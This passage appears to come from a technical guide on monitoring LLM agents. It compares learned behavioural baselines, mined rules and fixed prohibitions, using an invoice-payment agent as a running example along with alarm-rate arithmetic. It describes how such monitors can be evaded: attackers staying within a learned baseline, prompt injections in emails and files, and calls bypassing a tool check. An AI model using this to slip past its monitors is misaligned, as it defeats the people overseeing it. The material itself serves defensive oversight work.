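Two tools can share a level because their order is irrelevant or because one of them is optional, and the published procedure does not distinguish these cases. In the invoice agent's three common orders, the earliest position of approval is fourth, and payment can also come fourth because small invoices skip approval. The procedure would therefore put both tools on the same level and split R-L-M-A-P into R-L-M-A and R-L-M-P. R-L-M-P-A, in which the agent pays before it requests approval, splits into the same two units, so the check on order would accept it. The check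 on conditions would probably not catch it either.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. For each, they generated 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but inconsistent content.

They compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the traces without it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

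$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: with TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
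| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

TraceAegis improved every model's score, but results still depended on the model. If each test contained about 300 benign traces, as the scores imply, the false alarm rate for the clinic agent was about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma. A learned baseline can therefore produce many false alarms if a weak model writes or checks its rules.

In the purchasing test, the check on order was more reliable than the check on content. With every model, TraceAegis found all 150 traces with an unfamiliar order, but it found only 64 to 130 of the 150 with a familiar order and inconsistent content.

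The researchers then removed the levels, so that the language model had to write rules from whole runs. On the clinic test, the F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS. Flagging every trace in this balanced test would have scored 0.67. In one example, the model merged visits to three departments into a single rule and left out part of the oncology visit. Removing the rules about conditions lowered the scores much less, to 0.91 and 0.89.

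*TraceAegis* also reports a test at a technology company, whose security team deliberately disrupted an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The system found 132 of 140 anomalies in the order of calls, a recall of 94%. This agent followed a mostly fixed workflow, which suits the method. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the test, so it does not show how much work the alarms would create for the company.

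### Trajectory Guard: judging a run as a sequence

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a neural network instead of explicit rules. Advani began with a simpler method that turned each step of a run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and averaged the embeddings. He then used three standard anomaly detectors to find unusual averages. Their F1 scores were 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53.

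Averaging failed for much the same reason it did with surprise scores. If one step in ten is wrong, the average moves by only a tenth of the difference between the wrong step and the right one. Averaging also discards the order of the steps. R-L-M-A-P and R-L-M-P-A have the same average if the calls are otherwise identical, although the agent pays too early in the second.

Advani next trained a model to recognise which task each run belongs to. This raised the F1 score to about 0.82, but the model still ignored the order of steps and worked poorly across different log formats.

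The final version reads the embeddings in order with a recurrent network, which updates a summary after each step. The summary of a complete run is a list of 128 numbers. Another network turns the task description into a list of the same length. Training combines two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(t, r) - d(t, r') + 1\bigr) + 0.5\,E$$

Here $t$ is the task, $r$ is its own run, $r'$ is a run for another task, and $d$ is the distance between two lists. The first term is zero only if the task is at least 1 closer to its own run than to the other run, so the network learns which steps suit which task. $E$ is the network's error in reconstructing the original steps from the summary. Reducing $E$ teaches the network which sequences are normal, because it reconstructs familiar sequences more accurately than strange ones.

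In a separate test, the network had an F1 score of 0.92 with both goals, 0.82 with only the first and 0.75 with only the second.

The training data consisted of 5,752 good runs from two public datasets. For the main test, GPT-5 created the bad runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. Advani reports F1 scores of 0.88 on one dataset, 0.94 on the other and 0.92 overall, with an overall precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, scored 0.95 on the same runs but took 603 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 milliseconds for Trajectory Guard on a graphics processor.

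Trajectory Guard was also tested on two further datasets. Its recall was 0.86 on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Neither dataset included normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have had perfect recall. The results are encouraging only because Trajectory Guard also had few false alarms in the main test, though the normal runs in that test came from different sources.

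The main test may also have been too easy. GPT-5 produced the bad runs in the test in the same way as the bad runs Advani used to choose the alarm threshold. Inserting steps makes a run longer, so the network could have learned to treat length as a sign of a bad run. The F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes this drop to the fixed length of the summary, which uses 128 numbers for every run, however long.

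### What learning saves and what it finds

The most practical advantage of learning is that nobody has to write every rule. The purchasing agent in the TraceAegis test had 48 tools just for submitting requests, and the right one depended on the item, the budget and the purchasing method. Writing rules for all these combinations would be slow, and the log already contains examples of them. AgentGuardian similarly produces a separate policy for each tool and agent without anyone listing the permitted inputs.

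A learned baseline can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated. For example, the invoice agent might email the same supplier 40 times in one run without breaking a written rule. Each repeated email scores 2.7 in the table of counts, so the run's total exceeds 100, while the highest total for a common order is 3.6. A monitor that checked only the highest-scoring step would miss this run, so it makes sense to check the total as well.

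AgentGuardian's six alarms about invented files and irrelevant tools are better evidence for this advantage because they came from the agent's own mistakes, which nobody had planned for the test or written a rule against. The learned policies flagged these mistakes because the agent had behaved differently during staging.

A learned baseline can also reveal behaviour that the people describing a workflow have forgotten or never knew. An accounts clerk may say that the agent always looks up the supplier once, when in the logged runs it often repeats the lookup after a timeout. A rule based on the clerk's description would cause false alarms that a learned baseline would avoid.

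### Rare work, logged misconduct and unexplained scores

A learned baseline flags rare but legitimate work. A larger log helps, but even after 200 logged runs, about 3% of the invoice agent's new runs would take steps in an unfamiliar order. Broader patterns reduce these false alarms, but a broad enough pattern accepts almost anything, as AgentGuardian's patterns from 10 samples showed.

Any misconduct in the log also becomes part of the baseline. Suppose one R-L-P run, in which the agent paid without matching the order, were added to the 194 runs. The surprise score for payment after a lookup would fall from 5.3 to 4.6, so the monitor would still flag the next such payment. With ten of these runs added, the score would be 3.0, slightly lower than the score for a legitimate email. A monitor based on counts can therefore still flag misconduct when the log contains a few bad runs, whereas a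 graph that accepts every logged step would permit the payment after a single example.

Someone reviewing the log before training would probably catch a missing order match, but not a mistake that everyone in the department takes for normal practice.

Learned scores also explain little, although this depends on the method. A surprise score can at least identify the step, so the monitor could report that payment had never followed a lookup in 194 runs. AgentGuardian can name the path or input that failed its check. Trajectory Guard scores the run as a whole, so a clerk would have to read the run to find out whether the agent paid the wrong supplier or just used an unusual sequence of lookups.

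Even when it is clear why a run is unusual, someone still has to judge whether it is harmful, either in advance or when the alarm goes off.

An attacker may also try to stay within the baseline. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard. Only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector, and it evaluated neither of those two systems. Published recall may therefore overstate how often a detector catches an attacker who knows what the agent's normal runs look like.

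### Small tests and artificial runs

The tests of these systems are small or synthetic, and often both. AgentGuardian wrote its own tasks for both of its applications. TraceAegis's benchmark used simulated clinic and purchasing agents, and Trajectory Guard's main test used errors generated by GPT-5. Trajectory Guard's additional datasets and TraceAegis's company test are more realistic, but neither was used to measure false alarms during ordinary use.

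Bad runs are also much more common in these tests than they would be in deployment, which makes precision look better. They made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of the 165 test runs were failures.

Research on learned baselines for agents is still relatively scarce. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, nine of them on detecting anomalies in runs. Six of those nine mainly use language models to judge runs against a task, specification or safety requirement. The survey also lists public datasets, but many contain benchmark runs or deliberately introduced errors. SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with programming agents, is an exception and could provide more realistic legitimate runs for a test.

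Good results on one dataset may be a poor guide to results on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. The detectors gave a hijacked run a higher score than a legitimate one 47% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A detector trained and tested on AgentDojo did so 99.6% of the time, but superficial features, such as fixed phrases in the attacks, distinguished hijacked from legitimate runs in that dataset.

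These detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so the result does not apply directly to a baseline learned only from normal runs. The two datasets also differed in almost everything, including their tools. The finding is still a reason for caution about systems like Trajectory Guard, which learned from public datasets rather than from the agent it would monitor. The invoice agent's own log is a safer source, even if much smaller.

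A new tool can cause a similar problem within one company. When Abbasi and colleagues hid some of the tools' names during testing, the detectors that had performed best with familiar tools performed worst once fewer than about half of the calls used tools from the training data. These detectors had never learned what to do with an unknown tool. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely solved this. For the invoice agent, it would be simpler to flag any call to a seventh tool until somebody has approved the tool and the log contains enough examples of its normal use.

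## Combining written rules with learned profiles

A written rule that flags every unfamiliar tool until somebody approves it makes up for a weakness in a learned profile. A company can combine written rules and learned profiles across the whole baseline, because they tend to miss different runs.

### What each approach misses

If the invoice agent tries to pay a $9,000 invoice without approval but follows its most common sequence, R-L-M-P, a learned profile based only on the order of steps will not flag the payment, but the written approval rule will block it.

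Suppose a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details in the company's records and, within an hour, submits 40 invoices of $4,800 against that supplier's open orders. Each invoice matches an order and none needs approval, so the agent pays all 40 to the account in the supplier's record. The company loses $192,000, although the agent has broken no written rule.

A profile of volume would flag these payments early. Say the company has 10,000 suppliers and pays each one every ten days on average. If payments were independent of each other, the probability of three or more to one supplier in a day would be

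$$1 - e^{-0.1}\left(1 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.00015$$

That is about 1.5 suppliers a day, so a monitor that held every third payment would cause one or two false alarms a day and limit the loss to $9,600.

Holding the second payment would halve the loss but flag about 47 suppliers a day. The company could apply this stricter limit only to suppliers whose bank details changed in the past month. With 100 such suppliers, the limit would add one false alarm every two days. Suppliers often send several invoices together, so the company should take these rates from its own log rather than from the formula.

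The company has to act on an alarm from either monitor, because if it waited for both to agree, it would miss the $9,000 payment and the 40 small ones. This means more false alarms: if each monitor flags a different 3% of legitimate runs, together they flag 6%. Some fraud will still get past both, such as a single $3,000 invoice that matches a false purchase order.

### Mining rules from the log

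Once the company knows that three payments a day to one supplier are rare, it can write a rule limiting them. Specification mining automates the search for such rules. Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus introduced the term in 2002 for software that observes a running program and summarises its frequent patterns as a specification. A programmer can then correct the specification.

A simple miner starts with templates, such as "$x$ happens before every $y$". It fills in each pair of tools and counts how often the resulting rule holds. In the 194 runs with a common order, the invoice agent made 186 payments, and the miner might propose these rules:

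| Candidate rule | Holds in the log | Decision by the agent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Match before every payment | 186 of 186 payments | Approve |
| Approval before every payment | 36 of 186 payments | Reject |
| Approval before every payment over $5,000 | 36 of 36 payments | Approve |
| No email and payment in the same run | 194 of 194 runs | Reject, because it would forbid payment confirmations |

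The last candidate rule has never been broken, but only because the agent has never needed to do both. A person must therefore approve the rules.

A person also has to correct the numbers. If the largest payment made without approval in the log was $4,870 and the smallest made with approval was $5,340, any limit between them would fit the log equally well. The 36 payments also don't prove that the agent always asks for approval. If it skipped approval for 8% of large invoices, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no skipped approvals in a sample of 36.

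Candidate rules that almost always hold can be the most useful. If a match came before 184 of 186 payments, the other two payments would be either violations or legitimate exceptions that nobody had mentioned, and the owner could read both runs in a few minutes.

The owner's work grows quickly with the number of tools. Six tools give 30 ordered pairs per template, while the 48 tools of the purchasing agent in the TraceAegis test would give 2,256, so it makes sense to mine rules only about calls that can do damage. AgentGuardian comes close to this way of working, since people can read and edit its learned policies.

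### Estimating the chance of a violation

Logs can also be used to estimate how likely an agent is to break a written rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that does this, originally called Pro2Guard. The paper shares three authors with AgentSpec. An expert first defines an unsafe state, such as a household robot being out of the kitchen for ten minutes with the stove on. The software reduces each moment of a run to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another.

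These counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if the probability falls below a chosen threshold. The expert can also rule out impossible transitions, which then get a probability of zero instead of a small added count.

All 36 of the invoice agent's logged runs that reached the state "over $5,000, matched, not yet approved" went on to approval. If the only possible next steps are approval and payment, adding one to each count gives a 37/38 probability of staying safe, or 97.4%. A threshold of 0.9 would let the run continue, while a threshold of 0.98 would interrupt every large invoice.

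Prediction adds little here because the monitor can enforce the approval rule by blocking the payment when the agent proposes it. Prediction is more useful when acting at the last moment would be too late to prevent a violation, as when a car no longer has time to brake. It could also help with the rule that a confirmation email must follow every payment, because the monitor could hold a payment if past runs suggested that the email was unlikely to follow.

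Wang and Wei tested the monitor on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini to do simulated household tasks. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
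| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, largely because it blocked most work. Warning the model was a much better compromise, although one run in seven was still unsafe under that approach.

The monitor was also very sensitive to the threshold in a driving simulator, whose control software does not use a language model. The false alarm rate on safe drives was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Wang and Wei report that, at 0.3, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but the warning came less than a second before in three of the seven scenarios.

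The researchers learned each model from only 30 traces. They calculated that estimating the probability to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even with that many traces, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts.

### Fixed limits around a learned policy

Another way to combine the approaches is to write down a few absolute prohibitions and let software learn the rest. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, call their version learned capability governance. Their system, AgentWarden, controls which tools an agent may use in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. OpenClaw offers at least 15 tools in every session, even if the task is only to summarise a document.

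AgentWarden's learned policy takes the type of task and the user's trust level, and decides which of 17 tools to offer. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to maximise a reward:

$$R = U - 0.3\left(1 - \frac{\text{tools used}}{\text{tools offered}}\right) - 5B$$

$U$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the number of calls that a separate safety check blocked. The policy therefore scores higher when it offers only tools that the agent will use.

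Fixed limits then override the learned policy's choice. The agent can never start other agents, and the policy can offer shell commands only to users at trust level 4 or 5.

The learned part of AgentWarden failed in production testing. Both trained versions offered a single tool, memory search, for every type of task. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to training in a simulation where the agent always used a fixed share of the tools it was offered. AgentWarden now detects this failure and returns to hand-written defaults.

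The prohibitions could not have prevented this failure because they limit only what the policy may add. A company that lets software choose an agent's tools should also list the tools that the software may not remove. For the invoice agent, these would include order matching and approval requests.

In a test with 100 tasks, the hand-written defaults reduced the average number of tools offered from 13.0 to 5.8, and the learned policy reduced it further to 4.5, so most of the reduction came from the defaults. The paper is a preprint, and its figures need some caution because it gives the improvement in real sessions as 337% in one place and 952% in another.

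In a separate test of 500 tasks, the fixed prohibitions blocked all 78 attempts to run shell commands or start other agents. A small language model judged the less obvious calls and wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

But restricting tools hardly helped against attacks that misuse permitted tools. On AgentDojo, where emails and files contain malicious text meant to redirect the agent, the attacks' success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. The invoice agent's prohibitions therefore have to cover the arguments passed to tools as well as the tools themselves.

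Prohibitions also work only on calls that the monitor receives. When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to another agent framework, DeepAgents, one of the framework's components ran shell commands directly on the computer and bypassed the check.

The invoice agent's learned profile should be able to raise an alarm or withhold a tool, but it should never permit something that a rule forbids. The company can also use the rules to remove bad runs from the log before training the profile.

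### A cheap check followed by a closer look

Having a language model read every run is slow and expensive, so Google's Agent Anomaly Detection first uses statistical methods to scan all traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then examines only those sessions, and a third layer analyses individual tool calls and their parameters if a case needs more attention (Help Net Security, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*).

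Google illustrates this with an agent that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool from a new starting point until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations. The first layer flags it for the number of repeated calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The finding has "Critical" severity and a probability of 95%.

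That 95% is the system's score for one session and does not measure its general accuracy. Neither Help Net Security nor Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* gives the system's recall or false alarm rate.

This design can reduce false alarms without the language model having to read every run. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 legitimate runs and 10 bad ones, and the first check flags 100 of the legitimate runs and 9 of the bad ones. The language model reads these 109 runs, about a tenth of the batch, and clears 90 legitimate ones and, by mistake, one bad one. The clerk gets 18 alarms, 8 of them genuine, so recall is 80% and precision is 44%.

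However, the second check can't catch anything the first one has discarded. The unapproved $9,000 payment looks statistically ordinary, so it might never reach the language model. The monitor should therefore check every run against the written rules, including runs that look statistically ordinary.

Another limitation is that Google's analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop the call it is analysing. A company can program the agent's software to retrieve the findings and block later calls. This could interrupt a series of 40 payments, but it would be too late to stop a single bad payment.

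The system also needs a lot of data. The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of its development kit for Python. Tracing and logging must be on, the logs must include the text of prompts and responses, and the company must store them in the United States. Agents that do not meet these conditions do not appear in the system's list of agents, so a company cannot rely on that list as a complete inventory.

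Access is still by request, in a private preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which run to 21 October 2026, list no public preview or general release. Google told Help Net Security that it is working on letting customers write their own detectors, which would combine plain language with deterministic rules, and test them on past traffic. Such a test would show the head of accounts payable how many alarms a new rule would have caused last month.

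For now, Google offers written rules in a separate product, semantic governance policies, which has been in public preview since June. Customers write limits in plain English, and the product checks each proposed tool call against them before the call runs. A dry-run mode records its decisions without blocking anything. Google Cloud's metrics for the policy engine include language-model token use, so a model apparently interprets the rules. The rules therefore lack the certainty of a logical formula, and the $5,000 limit should be enforced in ordinary code.

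Google also keeps misuse detection separate from anomaly detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a threat detector that looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to malicious addresses, and works alongside anomaly detection.

### Choosing for each layer

A company does not have to choose one approach for the whole agent. It can work through these steps for each layer of behaviour:

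1. Try to state the norm so that a program can check it from the log. If this is possible, write the rule and use it from the first run.
2. If nobody can state the norm, or the rule still permits something costly, check whether the log has enough clean runs to learn a profile. If it does not, set a provisional limit by hand.
3. Estimate what a miss and a false alarm would cost, and use this to decide whether the monitor should block the call, hold it for a clerk, send an alert or only keep a record.

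If a clerk's check costs $10 and can prevent a loss of $4,800, it pays for itself as long as more than one alarm in 480 is genuine. A repeated lookup that wastes two cents is never worth a $10 check. This calculation overstates the value of noisy monitors, though, because people who see hundreds of false alarms stop checking alarms carefully.

The steps might lead to the following choices for the invoice agent. Order and arguments each have two rows because mistakes around a payment do far more harm than mistakes elsewhere.

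| Layer | Can someone state the norm? | Useful history? | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Yes | Not needed | An outsider starts payments | A new clerk waits for access | Rule; block |
| Permitted tools | Yes | Not needed | The agent edits bank details | A new tool waits for approval | Rule; block |
| Order around payments | Yes | Not needed | An unapproved payment | A late payment | Rule; block |
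| Order elsewhere | Only partly | 200 runs; about 3% of new runs unfamiliar | Usually a wasted call | About 30 checks a day | Profile; record only |
| Payee and amount | Yes, from the lookup and match | Not needed | Money goes to the wrong account | A late payment | Rule; block |
| Usual amount for a supplier | No | Too little for most suppliers | An inflated invoice | A few minutes of a clerk's time | Provisional limit, then profile; hold |
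| Data touched | Yes | Not needed | Bank details leak | A delayed email | Rule; block |
| Volume and timing | Only roughly | After a month end | Up to $192,000 in an hour | One or two checks a day | Provisional limit, then profile; hold |
| Contact with other agents | Only who may send invoices | Needs the purchasing agent's log too | The agent pays a false order | A clerk checks a real order | Rule for senders; profile for orders; alert |

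The provisional limits may have to last a long time. If the company pays a supplier every ten days, it will take 300 days to record 30 payments. Until then, the monitor could compare each invoice with those from similar suppliers, which would catch an office-supplies bill for $40,000 but probably not a bill for twice the supplier's usual amount.

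## Testing the baseline, setting alarms and keeping it current

The choices for the invoice agent depend on guesses about how often each rule or profile will be wrong. Before letting a monitor hold payments, the company should measure those error rates on runs that were not used to build the baseline. It then has to keep measuring them, because the agent, its tools and the invoices all change.

### Holding out later runs

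Suppose the log has grown to 28 days, or 28,000 runs. The company can learn the profile from the first 14 days, choose the alarm threshold using the next seven, and count errors on the last seven. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* similarly recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline.

Splitting the runs at random would make the test too easy. Suppose the supplier database slows down on day 24, and the agent repeats its lookup in 300 runs. A random split would put about half of those runs in the training data, so a repeated lookup would already count as normal when the profile was tested on the rest. In real use, the monitor would have raised 300 alarms that day, and a test on the last seven days would reveal them.

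Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted that the developers in a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors had already seen training data very similar to the test data. The evaluation's low false alarm rates were therefore weak evidence.

The company should also freeze everything else before the test starts. Snowflake, a cloud data company, freezes the data, prompts, choice of models and policy settings for each run of its detector of dangerous agent activity. If a model fails or returns malformed output, the detector reports a failure instead of counting the session as harmless. Otherwise, a monitor that crashed on every tenth run would appear to have a lower false alarm rate.

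### Replaying known faults

At about one bad run a day, the last week contains only about seven, and nobody may know which they are. Seven is too few to measure recall, so the company has to create more bad runs. It can copy legitimate runs from the last week and introduce one fault into each, such as paying a different account or requesting approval after the payment instead of before it.

The copies should differ from real runs only in the fault. If every faulty run is also longer, as in the main test of Trajectory Guard, a monitor can score well by flagging long runs.

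The company should report recall separately for each kind of fault. If it replays ten runs of each of ten kinds of fault, a recall of 90% could mean that the monitor misses one run of each kind, or that it misses all ten payments to the wrong account, which would be much worse for this agent.

Edited logs cannot show how the agent would react to an attack. The company test in *TraceAegis* was more realistic because the security team hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent fetched during its work. In one variant, the agent then wrote its report before verifying its findings. The company using the invoice agent could send invoices with hidden instructions to a copy of the agent whose payment tool moves no money.

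Recall is probably higher on replayed faults than on new ones, because somebody has already thought of the replayed faults. The company can narrow the gap a little by adding every real incident to the replay set.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The last week also gives a false alarm rate, which the company should convert into alarms per day. Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 runs a day, one of them is bad, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 3% false alarm rate. The monitor would then raise about 30 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a day, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine.

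In general, if $b$ is the share of runs that are bad, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The rate $f$ multiplies almost all the runs, while $r$ multiplies only the few bad ones. Perfect recall would therefore raise precision only from 2.9% to 3.2%. A lower false alarm rate helps far more:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision at 90% recall |
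|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 23% |
| 0.09% | 0.9 | 50% |

In practice, recall would fall as the company made the monitor less sensitive, so the lower rows are optimistic.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection and published a journal version, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million audit records a day and had two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion record and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

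Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions, but the arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

The unit of his rates also matters. A thousand runs of the invoice agent contain about 4,100 tool calls, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% per call would raise about 41 false alarms a day, while one with a rate of 3% per run would raise about 30. Buyers have to convert both rates to the same unit before they can compare two products.

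Investigating alarms can still be worth the money at a precision of 3%. A $10 check that could prevent a $4,800 loss breaks even if one alarm in 480 is genuine, and 3% is far above that. But if only one run a month is bad, about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, and the company spends about $10,000 on checks for each bad run it catches. It rarely knows in advance which of these situations it is in, so it should revise the estimate once its clerks have investigated a few hundred alarms.

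### TraceAegis with realistic numbers

Published scores need the same conversion. In its clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, *TraceAegis* had a precision of 0.967, a recall of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.965. The paper does not state how many benign traces the test used, but these three figures determine it:

1. The test had 300 abnormal traces. The system caught 289 and missed 11.
2. A precision of 0.967 means that it flagged about 299 traces, so about 10 alarms were false.
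3. It therefore made 21 errors. An accuracy of 0.965 means that errors made up 3.5% of the test, which must have contained about $21/0.035 = 600$ traces.

About 300 of the test traces were therefore benign, and half were abnormal. Ten false alarms among those 300 give a false alarm rate of about 3.3%. The purchasing agent had about 21 false alarms in 300, or 7%.

If one run in 1,000 were bad, the clinic monitor would raise about 33 false alarms and 0.96 true ones a day. Its precision would fall from 96.7% to 2.8%, and that of the purchasing agent's monitor would fall from 93% to 1.3%.

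Recall and the false alarm rate do not depend on the share of bad runs, so a balanced test can still measure both. But 300 benign traces are too few to confirm that the false alarm rate is as low as a company needs. Ten false alarms in 300 traces are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 6%, or 16 to 60 alarms a day. Having no false alarms in 300 could only rule out rates above about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09%, the company would need about 3,300 legitimate runs without a false alarm. The invoice agent produces that many legitimate runs in less than four days, so its owner can run a much more informative test than most researchers can.

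### Setting the threshold from the clerks' time

The company should start from the number of alarms that people can properly investigate. If a clerk has two hours a day and each alarm takes ten minutes, the clerk can investigate 12 a day. The limits on payments to one supplier already produce about two alarms a day, which leaves about ten for the learned profile.

To choose the threshold, the company takes the 7,000 runs from the week set aside for this and finds the score that only 70 of them exceed, which gives ten alarms a day. It then counts alarms in the final week to check that the rate holds. The daily counts matter as well as the average, because an average of ten a day could mean two on most days and 60 at the end of the month.

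Next, the company measures recall at this threshold. Suppose it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Compared with the setting that raises 30 false alarms, the company saves $200 a day by making 20 fewer checks, but it misses an extra 0.3 bad runs a day, which cost $1,440 at $4,800 each. The company should therefore pay for more of the clerks' time. Basing the threshold on existing staff makes sense only if the company has checked whether the staffing level is right.

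Axelsson also thought that low precision would soon lead a security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old advice that burglars should get past electronic alarms during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

One way to improve precision without missing more bad runs is to apply the profile only to the 100 suppliers with new bank details, as with the stricter payment limit. Suppose runs involving these suppliers include half of all bad runs but total only ten a day. With 90% recall and a 3% false alarm rate, the monitor would raise about 0.3 false alarms and 0.45 true ones a day, a precision of about 61%. The other half of the bad runs would need a different check.

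Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. An alarm from a detector with 90% recall and a 3% false alarm rate multiplies the odds of misconduct by 30. If one supplier in 1,000 is fraudulent, a first alarm raises the probability of fraud to about 3%, and a second, independent alarm raises it to about 47%. But alarms about the same supplier are often not independent, because an unusual invoice layout can trigger one every time. Waiting also doesn't help against a single large theft.

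Alarms with the same cause should reach the clerk as one case. The 300 repeated lookups on day 24 all came from a slow database, and one person could have dealt with them in ten minutes.

AWS recommends separate queues, with automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for security problems. This would keep alerts about slow lookups away from the clerk who checks payments.

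The response to an alarm needs testing too. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends testing the procedure for isolating an agent every quarter. It warns that if a company stops an agent's process without revoking its credentials, somebody can restart the agent with the same permissions. It recommends saving the agent's memory and pending operations first, then revoking its credentials, then alerting the workflows that depend on it. When alarms go to a clerk, the company can occasionally add a fake bad run to the queue to see whether the clerk catches it.

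### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Companies rarely publish what happened to their alarms. An undated post by Snowflake is an exception. The company reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in a frozen sample of internal data:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
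| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were genuine, precision would be only 8%. The confirmed share is close to the invoice agent's 3%, but this is a coincidence. Snowflake's detector judges whether activity looks dangerous, mainly whether a person is using an agent for a cyberattack or other unauthorised work. It does not compare a session with the agent's own past, as a learned baseline would.

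The review also cannot provide recall or a false alarm rate, because it covers only flagged sessions. Snowflake says the results do not represent accuracy in production.

Much of the wrongly flagged work was defensive security review, troubleshooting and checking of permissions, which involve the same actions as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence could replace context, such as who had asked for the work and whether they had permission. A learned baseline would avoid some of these alarms if troubleshooting were common in its log, but it would probably still flag an engineer's first security review.

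Snowflake requires reviewers to give a reason for each decision, and nobody can overwrite the decision. For the invoice agent, such records would show which alarms are repeatedly false and supply labelled runs for the next test.

Accuracy is a poor target for any of these detectors. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. In its plans for the next phase, Snowflake cites an accuracy of 98.2% with fast decision models.

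### Events that call for a new baseline

All of these measurements describe the agent as it was during the test. Several kinds of change can make them out of date:

| Change | Example for the invoice agent | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model | Process stored invoices with the new version and compare the runs |
| Prompt | A new instruction tells the agent to confirm every payment by email | Do the same, and check that only the intended behaviour changed |
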